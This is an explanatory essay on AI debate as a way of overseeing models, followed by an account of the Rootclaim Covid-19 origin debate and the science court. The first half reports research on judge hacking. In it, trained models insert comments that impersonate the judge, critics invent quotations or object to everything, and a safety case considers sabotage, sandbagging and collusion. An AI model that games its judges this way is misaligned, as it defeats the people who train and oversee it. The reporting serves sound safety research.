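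Known answers can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several collections of problems because the official answers were too unreliable. In one collection, the debates helped expose mismatches between the programming tasks and their tests, which the researchers could confirm by going back to the tasks. If a judge and an expert disagree about a policy report, there may be no such way to tell which of them is wrong.

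## Judges' biases and debaters trained to win

Suppose a judge marks solutions to mathematics problems and gets one in five wrong at random. The judge accepts 80 per cent of correct solutions and 20 per cent of incorrect ones. A model trained on these verdicts will still learn mathematics, because a correct solution receives, on average, four times as much reward as an incorrect one.

Another judge makes no mistakes, except that it accepts any solution containing the words "as Euler proved". If only one solution in a thousand contains them, this judge will look almost perfect in a test. But once the model happens to use those words in a wrong solution, it gets the full reward, and training soon leads it to put them in every solution, all of which the judge accepts.

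The careless judge's errors average out because they are random, but the error about Euler is systematic, so a model can learn to cause it. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors.

If a debater falsely claims that Euler proved a result, the opponent can point out the error, which is a good reason to hope that debate makes judges harder to exploit. But the opponent is trained on the same judge's decisions, and may also learn to exploit its biases, for example by writing objections in capital letters if the judge finds those more convincing.

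People have such weaknesses too. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raised the possibility that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, just as it might find one in the software that runs the debate. A debater could also try bribes or threats, which only need the judge to believe them, even if the debater could never follow through.

### Judges who already have an opinion

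A judge's strong prior belief is an obvious source of systematic error. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. Experts had checked the 121 claims against scientific papers. The claims were quite specific, so someone could be right that masks help, for example, and still not know how homemade cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

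Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned side. The judges gave an answer before and after:

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

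The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. Debate itself raised each group's accuracy by about 7 points. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

Most of the contrast comes from a single adviser's effect on mainstream judges. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.9 per cent for sceptics. The sceptics may simply have trusted the adviser less, since they were also a little less likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong.

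Debate did better than consultancy mainly because fewer judges abandoned right answers. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. Among judges who started out wrong and very confident, consultancy, with its single adviser, corrected 42 per cent and debate 33 per cent, though this difference too could be chance.

Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges. Those with personas modelled on the human participants were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8 per cent for AI judges without personas. They tested claims about climate change only with AI judges, so their evidence about human judges comes entirely from claims about Covid-19.

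Carro and colleagues chose less political subjects for their October 2026 study. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). About half the judges started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will tend to misjudge more specific claims about how governments regulated them.

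The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. These are the results for human judges:

| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

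The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, so each figure comes from only about a hundred people. The judges in the debate condition also started ten points lower than those with a single adviser and had more room to improve. They finished about nine points higher. The gain on related points could be due to chance.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. After a debate, 61.3 per cent of all judgements were correct, compared with 74 per cent of those where the judge reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

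AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. For most of the other models, the change could be due to chance. Many of these models had probably already learned the facts in training, so a debate could add little.

The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent and lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each judge to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its assigned view may only have been following instructions.

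### More than one judge

If judges make independent errors, a majority vote removes many of them. Suppose each judge is right 57.6 per cent of the time, as people were after a debate. A majority of three would be right about 61 per cent of the time, and a majority of seven about 66 per cent.

Voting lowers accuracy when the judges share a bias. If a misleading argument leaves each judge with a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of seven 29 per cent.

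According to Carro and colleagues, the theoretical paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries may limit this. The danger is greater in a recursive debate because the debaters choose which small claim the judge ends up seeing. A judge who misjudges 1 per cent of such claims might be wrong in nearly every debate if a dishonest debater can steer towards those claims. With a diverse jury, the debater has to find a claim that most of the jurors get wrong, and there should be fewer of those.

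Both kinds of vote in the table gained almost 20 points, which fits this argument. Carro and colleagues computed these votes afterwards from judgements that people had already given, without convening juries. In a weighted vote, one very confident judge can outvote two who are unsure, which helps because more confident judgements tended to be more accurate. Letting people discuss the debate didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

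Discussion among AI judges helped only when the judges differed. In panels of seven that mixed several models, it raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which could be due to chance. Copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

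None of this work tests a jury against a debater trained to persuade it. In one experiment without debate, researchers trained a model on school mathematics until its wrong answers fooled an AI judge, then showed those answers to judges from other model families. A strict panel of three still accepted 55 per cent of them, so different models may share more blind spots than expected.

### Training by self-play

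In self-play, one model argues both sides, so it always faces an opponent about as good as itself. Training reinforces whatever the winning side did. OpenAI's 2018 post compared this to the way the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go. But unlike the rules of Go, a debate judge can be fooled, and a trick that succeeds earns as much reward as a good argument.

A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing the task any better, and judge hacking is one form of this. Kenton and colleagues say in their summary of their 2026 study that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the problem.

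In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems without an opposing debater, rewarding them according to a judge model that didn't have the right answers. In one pairing, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With a judge of only a billion parameters, acceptance reached 100 per cent and accuracy fell to 2 per cent.

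The wrong solutions often look sensible. In one that a fairly strong judge accepted, the model correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

Better judges were harder to fool, but none of them clearly improved accuracy on new problems. When Wang rewarded the larger of the two models for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points. The model could therefore have learned more mathematics from the same amount of training than it did from the judge's verdicts.

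Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. In 2024, they trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to debate questions about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't see. At each turn the model wrote two speeches. The researchers continued the debate to its end from each one, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in its side, whether or not that side was correct.

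The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after the debaters were trained to win. Similar training made a single adviser more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the advisers seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. Debaters that did well with their own judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). For advisers, the correlation was only 0.51, so the advisers had probably learned tricks that suited their own judge.

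Refutation seems to have added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate and 75 per cent after reading two cases written independently. Debates with one turn, in which neither debater can reply, did as well as debates with two. This may be because the replies were poor. In one published example, a fully trained debater gets stuck on the words "It's not big, but" and repeats them dozens of times.

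### Google DeepMind's test of reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues trained far more capable debaters in a study they published in August 2026. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze so that it couldn't learn from being fooled. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. The judge could solve about 66 per cent of them by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

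They compared three sources of reward for the solutions:

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between learning from a judge and learning from true answers. The gain of two points is modest, and the researchers think what happens later in training matters more. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell even as the model's reward kept rising. On questions without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy peaks, so trainers wouldn't know when to stop.

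The model without a critic learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model with a critic didn't learn to do this, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

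A further experiment suggests why such habits spread so easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning from true answers carried over much less well to new problems, but learning to please the judge suffered only a little. Once a model discovers a systematic error in the judge, it can exploit that error in other kinds of problems. A comment that fools the judge in a geometry problem will also fool it in a probability problem, where a method from geometry may be of no use.

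Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solution writer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes writing things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see them. With training, it stopped following the instruction and ended up about as accurate as usual. They call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead in earlier training might be harder to change than one following a prompt.

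The comparison between training with and without a critic was slightly uneven. To keep training with a critic stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. The writer therefore changed more slowly in debate, which may have delayed some hacking rather than prevented it. But this may not be the whole explanation, because slower training doesn't account for debate's higher peak. The researchers also matched earlier and later versions of the writer and critic against each other, and neither seemed to improve much after the first 40 per cent of training.

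### Why the critic had to be brief

In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge was mistaking length for substance.

If the critic always wins, the solution writer gets almost no reward whether it is right or wrong, so it has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore gave critics a word limit and deducted reward in proportion to the number of words over it. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced. With 150 words, critics became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated, but the solutions remained accurate.

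Kenton and colleagues expect that training current models with debate will end in judge hacking unless something restricts the players. Any such restriction also affects honest critics. A critic can expose a wrong sum in one sentence but might need pages to expose a hidden assumption in the middle of a long proof. A recursive debate could narrow the dispute until the objection fits into 150 words. This study used a single critique, or a critique and a reply.

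A critic can also recognize that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained critics using the true answers. One critic only had to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic.

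In the main experiment, the researchers instructed critics to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the answer. Critics often followed these instructions early in training but rarely did by the end, because they received no reward for agreeing. Many of their objections were to steps the writer had skipped. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a number in the problem had to be real. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics also invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the writer of misreading the question.

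### Critics that object to everything

Another project, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, shows this problem more clearly. Its researchers trained Qwen3 models on easier competition problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as one of the judges. The critics learned to condemn every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotional language. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed at first that the solution looked right, then denounced it in the last speech, when the writer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

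The solutions nevertheless became more accurate. Suppose a critic gets the judge to reject 80 per cent of correct solutions and 95 per cent of incorrect ones. A correct solution still earns four times as much reward as an incorrect one, the same ratio as with the careless judge who errs one time in five. Training can work as long as correct solutions earn more reward than incorrect ones, even when the verdicts are too unreliable to rely on. But as the critic gets better at persuading the judge to reject solutions, that difference will shrink.

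The published curves come from one random seed, so another run might look different. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems before training, and think this is why the other team restricted how long it could reason. The critic also spoke last in every debate. Simultaneous final speeches would remove that advantage, and a penalty might discourage baseless objections, if someone can recognise them.

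The critics in these two studies learned alongside the writer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined whether critics need to do so. Training is expensive, so they imitated it by selecting from the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. They imitated a writer trained to win by picking, from a random ten solutions, the one that did best with the judge, and a trained critic by picking the most damaging of ten critiques. Including replies to the critiques, this took 52,500 calls to the model per question and cost about $500.

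On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest made the answers less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this, but picking the most damaging critiques barely changed accuracy further on any of the three kinds of task. If this holds in real training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid teaching one to bluff.

Kenton and colleagues had the opposite experience. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Both findings can be right, because selection is much weaker than training. The best of ten solutions is still one the model would have written, while thousands of training steps can lead it to tricks it would never otherwise have tried. A fixed critic may be enough until the model learns to fool it. Arcadia Alignment suggests much the same explanation. Their main experiment had only 28 questions, so they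 couldn't rule out a small benefit from better critics.

### What else must hold before anyone trusts the result

A developer who wants to use a model trained through debate has to show more than that the judge's verdicts were accurate. Buhl and colleagues worked out what by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their example, an AI company uses the model as a research agent, and the worry is that it will sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The case rests on four claims:

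1. Training has brought the debaters close to best play.
2. Debaters close to best play give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share doesn't grow once the company starts using the model.
4. So small a share of errors can't cause a disaster in this setting.

It is hard to tell whether debaters are close to best play. When the reward stops changing, training has settled, but there might be better strategies that neither debater has tried. The accuracy of Google DeepMind's writer levelled off below what the same model reached with true answers. Either training had settled short of best play, or best play before that judge doesn't always lead to the right answer.

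A model could also hold back strong arguments on purpose, so Buhl and colleagues ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model hasn't passed up much reward. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and continue training its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. They say nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap.

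The claim about wrong answers depends on the judges. People can't judge every debate in a long training run, so a model would imitate them. The developer then has to limit both people's systematic errors and any the model adds when imitating them. Buhl and colleagues worry that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps by colluding with the debaters. They expect that showing the human input is good will be among the hardest parts of the case.

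A model might also be honest during training and change its behaviour afterwards. The proposed remedy is to keep training the model for as long as it is in use. Each of its answers and actions goes through a debate, and the developer regularly uses the verdicts to update the model.

The last claim is about the setting. In the sketch, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. Suppose the agent takes 500 actions in a session and gets one in a thousand wrong. If sabotage takes at least five wrong actions, and errors are independent, the agent has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of making that many. Deliberate errors wouldn't be independent, so the developer would also have to show that the agent can't save them up for one session or coordinate with copies in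 other sessions.

Before anyone uses the paper, a separate copy of the model debates it several times, and the company accepts it only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing a false paper, only one false paper in 100,000 would pass five debates. But a false paper that relies on a mistake judges reliably make will pass all five.

A paper may mislead through its framing or its choice of experiments even if every sentence in it is true, and a debate about whether it contains false claims wouldn't catch this. Buhl and colleagues hope that debates about the agent's individual actions would catch some of these problems.

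They don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. Their sketch also covers only settings where a disaster would require many bad actions. If a single bad action is enough, retraining the model afterwards comes too late.

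## A debate before human judges: the origin of Covid-19

Saar Wilf and Peter Miller debated the origin of Covid-19 for $100,000. Each believed his own side, and nobody can say for certain which of them argued for the correct answer. In the experiments on judges, the researchers knew the correct answer and hid it from the judges.

Wilf is an Israeli entrepreneur who runs Rootclaim, a project that tries to answer disputed questions by calculating probabilities. He offers to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions, and a debate decides the bet if the truth is unlikely to emerge otherwise. Rootclaim concluded that the Covid-19 virus had leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. Miller, a programmer who had looked into the question after a relative took up the leak theory, argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at Wuhan's Huanan Seafood Market.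 Scott Alexander describes the debate in detail in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024). Wilf and Miller had met in the comments on Alexander's blog, and Alexander held the stakes.

### Two judges and three rounds

Wilf and Miller advertised for judges on a forum for the blog's readers and agreed on two. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a doctorate from Stanford and a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with a doctorate from MIT and experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. They gave separate verdicts, and either could declare a draw.

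The first round was about the earliest cases, the second was about the virus's genes, and the third was about how to weigh all the evidence together. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place in the second round. Both sides shared their slides ten days before each round, and the judges sent written questions, which the debaters answered two days before the round. In each round, each side spoke for an hour and a half. The debaters then spent about three hours answering questions from the judges and each other.

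The $100,000 was a large part of Miller's savings. He estimated that a smart, unbiased judge would side with him 80 per cent of the time, so the chance of losing both judges was 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent. But this assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and two people who watch the same debate may well make the same mistake.

Both judges decided for Miller, and the result came out in February 2024.

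The theory of debate assumes two strong opponents, but these debaters were not equally matched. Miller had slides ready for almost every objection, and Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone. Wilf has since said he would prefer to debate in writing, where memory and quick replies matter less. Alexander sympathises but doubts a written debate would have changed the outcome.

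### The first patients

Miller's main evidence was the cluster of early cases at the market. The first confirmed patient was a vendor there who fell ill around 11 December 2019. The next four patients were also vendors there, and about half of the first 40 had some connection to the market.

Wilf disputed this on three grounds. A Mr Chen, who had no known connection to the market, had apparently fallen ill on 8 December. Investigators from the World Health Organization (WHO) had listed 92 suspicious illnesses from before the outbreak. And once the authorities suspected the market, doctors had mainly looked for the disease among people who had been there.

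Miller answered each point. He said that Chen had gone to hospital on 8 December with a dental problem and caught Covid-19 there on the 16th, and that the WHO team had examined the 92 illnesses and rejected them all. He also said that the authorities had begun looking for connections to the market only on 30 December, so that search could not explain the earliest cases. Wilf replied that the story about Chen came from an anonymous interview, and that whoever infected Chen must have been ill even earlier.

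A judge with 100 hours can check dates and find out what a WHO report says, but the report itself may be inconclusive. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), Alexander explains that the investigators traced 67 of the 92 patients and found no antibodies in any of them. But they tested the patients more than a year later, when antibodies might have faded. About 4.4 per cent of people in Wuhan had caught the virus by spring 2020, so a perfect test should have found about three infections among the 67, even if something else had made them ill in 2019. The investigators said the negative results could not rule out earlier infections. Researchers also found no antibodies in about 30,000 blood donations from autumn 2019, which is better evidence.

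Miller's other argument against an early start was that cases doubled about every 3.5 days. If the outbreak had begun four weeks earlier, cases would have doubled eight more times, and there would have been 256 times as many. Wilf answered that the virus might have spread more slowly at first.

### How surprising was the market?

Even if both sides had agreed about every patient, they would have disagreed about what the cluster meant. This disagreement can be expressed with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. If a dog is 90 per cent likely to bark when there is a burglar and 30 per cent likely to bark when there isn't, the ratio is 3, and hearing the dog bark triples the odds of a burglar.

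About one person in 10,000 in Wuhan was a vendor at the market. Miller argued that a virus from the laboratory could have surfaced anywhere in the city, so it had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surfacing at the market. If the virus came from wild animals, he argued, a market that sold them was the obvious place for it to surface.

Wilf attacked both parts of this ratio. He said that an animal virus could have reached people in places other than markets, and he put the chance that it would do so at this market below 3 per cent. He also thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1 per cent if the virus came from the laboratory, because the market was crowded and poorly ventilated, with cold, wet surfaces on which the virus could survive.

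| Figures used | Chance if a leak | Chance if from animals | Ratio in favour of animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's | 1 in 10,000 | close to 100% | about 10,000 |
| Miller's for a leak, Wilf's for animals | 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
| Wilf's | 1% | 3% | 3 |

To support his figure, Wilf pointed to later outbreaks in Chinese cities that had got rid of the virus. Several had started in seafood markets, including Beijing's Xinfadi, which sold no wild animals. Miller said that infected frozen fish had caused the Beijing outbreak. Chinese researchers had found the virus on five salmon in sealed packages from a supplier to the market. Wilf wasn't convinced, because frozen fish goes to many places besides markets.

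The judges could find out what Xinfadi sold, but not how often a leak in Wuhan would first be noticed at a seafood market, because that has happened at most once. Alexander started with a ratio of 10,000 and ended up with 500. He divided by four because the seafood market held only part of the city's wildlife trade. He then divided by five, mainly because Wilf disagreed so strongly, which was little more than a guess at how much weight to give an intelligent opponent.

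According to Wilf, the judges took Miller's figure of 1 in 10,000 more or less literally. The judges said that their calculations were not the main reason for their verdicts. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before attempting a calculation, and doubted that calculating was an appropriate way to estimate the answer. He included a calculation because it seemed fair after criticising Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren worked through the case both intuitively and by calculation, and was relieved when the results agreed. In his 10,000-word decision, he wrote that such calculations "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because they hide the intuitive judgements in the choice of evidence and numbers.

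### Why the totals were so far apart

To combine independent pieces of evidence, one multiplies their likelihood ratios. Suppose there are ten pieces, and Alice thinks each is three times as likely if the virus leaked as if it did not. Her combined ratio is 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. Bob thinks each piece is equally likely either way, so his is 1 to 1. A disagreement of only a factor of three on each piece is therefore enough to leave Alice almost certain of a leak while Bob's view hasn't changed.

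Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) started with odds of about 111 to 1 in favour of an animal origin, because natural outbreaks are much more common than leaks of engineered viruses. It then multiplied the odds of a leak by 20 because the outbreak began in Wuhan, by 8 because the virus resembled a combination of two others, and by another 8 because the virus has a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it enter human cells and that its close relatives lack. The remaining factors were all below 3. All the factors together multiplied the odds of a leak by 3,200, making a leak about 28 times as likely as an animal origin.

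Rootclaim considered the market in only one step of its calculation, where it weighed the market against the lack of a known natural source nearby and divided the odds of a leak by 2. Dividing by 10,000 instead would have given odds of more than 170 to 1 in favour of an animal origin.

Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer when the pieces of evidence depend on each other. Miller argued that the furin cleavage site was an odd design for a laboratory to choose. Suppose there was a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose its main part and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add the extra piece in front. If the choices are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 200. But engineers who were testing unusual designs might well do both. If engineers who made the first choice had a 1 in 2 chance of making the second, the combined chance is 1 in 20.

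During the debate, Miller showed a slide that multiplied about twenty such steps and put the chance of a leak at about 1 in 5 × 10^25. That would require an average of only about 1 in 19 per step. Alexander later arranged the analyses of both debaters, both judges and two onlookers in one layout, himself and Daniel Filan, who had followed the debate online. A reader's list of the totals, converted to ordinary odds and rounded, looks like this:

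| Person | Odds |
|---|---|
| Miller | 5 × 10^20 to 1 for animals |
| Stansifer (judge) | 1,300 to 1 for animals |
| Van Treuren (judge) | 300 to 1 for animals |
| Filan | 25 to 1 for animals |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 for animals |
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a leak |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 10^23. Even without the two debaters, the estimates differ by a factor of at least 50, although the other four people had followed the same arguments and agreed on the winner. Alexander suggests that Wilf train five other people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they independently get similar answers. Until someone does this, the method's precise figures deserve little trust.

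### Averaging the two sides

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that Rootclaim had lost partly because it estimated probabilities cautiously. It had allowed for errors in its own reasoning, so it never gave extremely low probabilities for evidence under an animal origin. Wilf said that when the judges couldn't decide a point, they ended up with "some average of the two", which favoured whichever side had given the more extreme figure.

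Suppose there are only two pieces of evidence, the market and the furin cleavage site. Miller says the market favours an animal origin by 10,000 to 1, and Wilf says it favours neither side. Wilf says the cleavage site favours a leak by 20 to 1, and Miller says it favours neither side. A judge who can't decide between them might split the difference by taking the square root of each ratio. The market then favours an animal origin by 100 to 1, and the cleavage site favours a leak by about 4.5 to 1. The two together favour an animal origin by about 22 to 1.

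Wilf says he could have argued for one in a million on the cleavage site. The judge would then have counted it as 1,000 to 1 and favored a leak by 10 to 1, without anyone having learned anything new about the virus.

He is right that averaging rewards exaggeration, but it is less clear that the judges averaged, since they said the calculations only supplemented their other reasoning. The scoring rule from OpenAI's physics debates would discourage exaggeration only if somebody could find out which claims are false, and in this debate nobody could say what the right ratio for the market was.

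Wilf has good reason to be cautious. A DNA test might match only one innocent person in a billion by chance. But if laboratories mix up one sample in 10,000, an innocent suspect's chance of matching is far higher than one in a billion. Alexander accepts this but warns against taking such caution too far. Anyone who lists a hundred ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, and gives each a 1 per cent chance, will conclude that it probably won't rise.

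Alexander first presented Miller's slide as a serious error that might have been partly a joke. One reader called the slide bad faith, since at such odds one would have to consider whether the laboratory had built a time machine. After Miller complained, Alexander apologised and said the slide had been entirely a joke at Rootclaim's expense. Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one in favour of a leak to show what the calculation would give without any allowance for human error, and Miller had answered with even more absurd numbers for the other side. Alexander had then replaced Wilf's figures with adjusted ones at his request, but Miller had never worked out adjusted figures and didn't ask for a change. The comparison therefore made Wilf look moderate and Miller reckless.

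### Evidence since the debate

Wilf was more confident of a leak after the debate than before it, and Rootclaim now puts the probability of a leak at 94 per cent. Alexander's estimate of that probability fell from about 50 to 10 per cent.

Early drafts of a grant proposal soon appeared, in which scientists from Wuhan and North Carolina had planned to add furin cleavage sites to bat coronaviruses. Miller had pointed out in the debate that the proposal was not funded and that it assigned this work to North Carolina. But a comment in the drafts suggested that the Wuhan laboratory would do some of the testing. Miller replied that this was not the kind of work needed to create the virus.

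Miller also used a 2022 study by Pekar and colleagues, which concluded that the virus probably entered the human population twice. Two introductions would fit a market full of infected animals better than a leak. But according to Econ Journal Watch's *Michael Weissman on Lab Leak and Science*, correcting an error in the study's calculation makes a single introduction more likely. Miller says that a single introduction could also have happened at the market. The judges had no practical way to check the statistics of every paper the debaters cited, so an error that neither debater noticed could have influenced the verdict.

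Other new evidence favours a market origin. A paper in *Cell* in September 2024 analysed genetic material collected at the market. Florence Débarre, one of the paper's authors, is quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Again Link Covid Pandemic Origin to Wuhan Market Animals* as saying the results are consistent with infected animals there but can't prove there were any. Rasmussen, in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, argues that the evidence as a whole fits a market origin and doesn't fit any proposed version of a lab leak, while granting that it is incomplete.

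New calculations have not narrowed the disagreement. In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, Levin (2025) multiplied four ratios, 2.3, 20, 27 and 12, to get odds of 14,900 to 1 in favour of a lab leak. The last two, which are based on the pattern of early cases in and around the market, together favour a leak by 324 to 1. Miller had estimated that the cluster at the same market favoured an animal origin by 10,000 to 1.

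The statistician Andrew Gelman explained in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?* (2025) why he couldn't say whether Levin was right. The analyst has to choose which facts count as data, and "lab leak" isn't a single hypothesis. It includes an engineered virus and a natural one that researchers had collected, for example, and the evidence has a different probability under each version. Gelman had not worked through the biological details, but his objection applies to any such calculation, including those of Rootclaim and the judges.

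Official assessments disagree as well. In December 2024, a report by Republicans in the US House of Representatives favoured a lab leak. A column in the Los Angeles Times (2024) objected that the report cited no scientific study supporting a leak, and noted that US intelligence agencies were divided. The CIA favoured a leak in January 2025, but with low confidence. In June 2025, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens leaned towards an animal origin but could not rule out a leak, because China had not provided the information needed to investigate it.

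Most scientists still favour an animal origin, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *COVID-19 lab leak theory*. Some well-informed people have shifted towards a lab leak. *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026) quotes Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to Covid-19, as saying that he once thought a natural outbreak almost certain and now considers a leak more likely.

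There is no independent answer to check the verdict against. Researchers have tested judges on narrower claims about Covid-19 that experts had already checked, but the most useful evidence about the origin of the virus may be gone. According to Alexander, the Chinese authorities had the market's animals killed without testing any of its raccoon dogs, a species that can carry the virus. The verdict is some evidence for an animal origin, but one lopsided debate with two judges can't show how reliable such verdicts are.

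### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed a public institution of this kind in 1967. Governments often have to decide technical questions on which experts disagree. In his proposal, which became known as the science court, advocates for each side would present evidence and question each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields.

The judges would rule only on disputed facts and leave policy to elected officials. They might decide how much radiation escapes from a type of reactor, for example, but not whether to build one. The question Wilf and Miller debated met this requirement, because it was about where the virus came from, not how to regulate laboratories or markets.

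A presidential advisory task force recommended testing the science court in 1976, but the federal government never set one up. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from policy so neatly. Someone has to choose which facts the court considers and how much evidence is enough, and a person who fears a new reactor will want a different standard of proof from one who needs the electricity. Critics also worried that an official verdict would make uncertain science look settled, and that advocates would try to win instead of helping the judges find the truth.

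In 1977, the governor of Minnesota proposed a science court to examine the health risks of a high-voltage power line that farmers were fighting. The farmers and the power companies never agreed on terms, and the court never met. Wilf and Miller could agree more easily because both wanted the debate and the verdict decided only who got the money.
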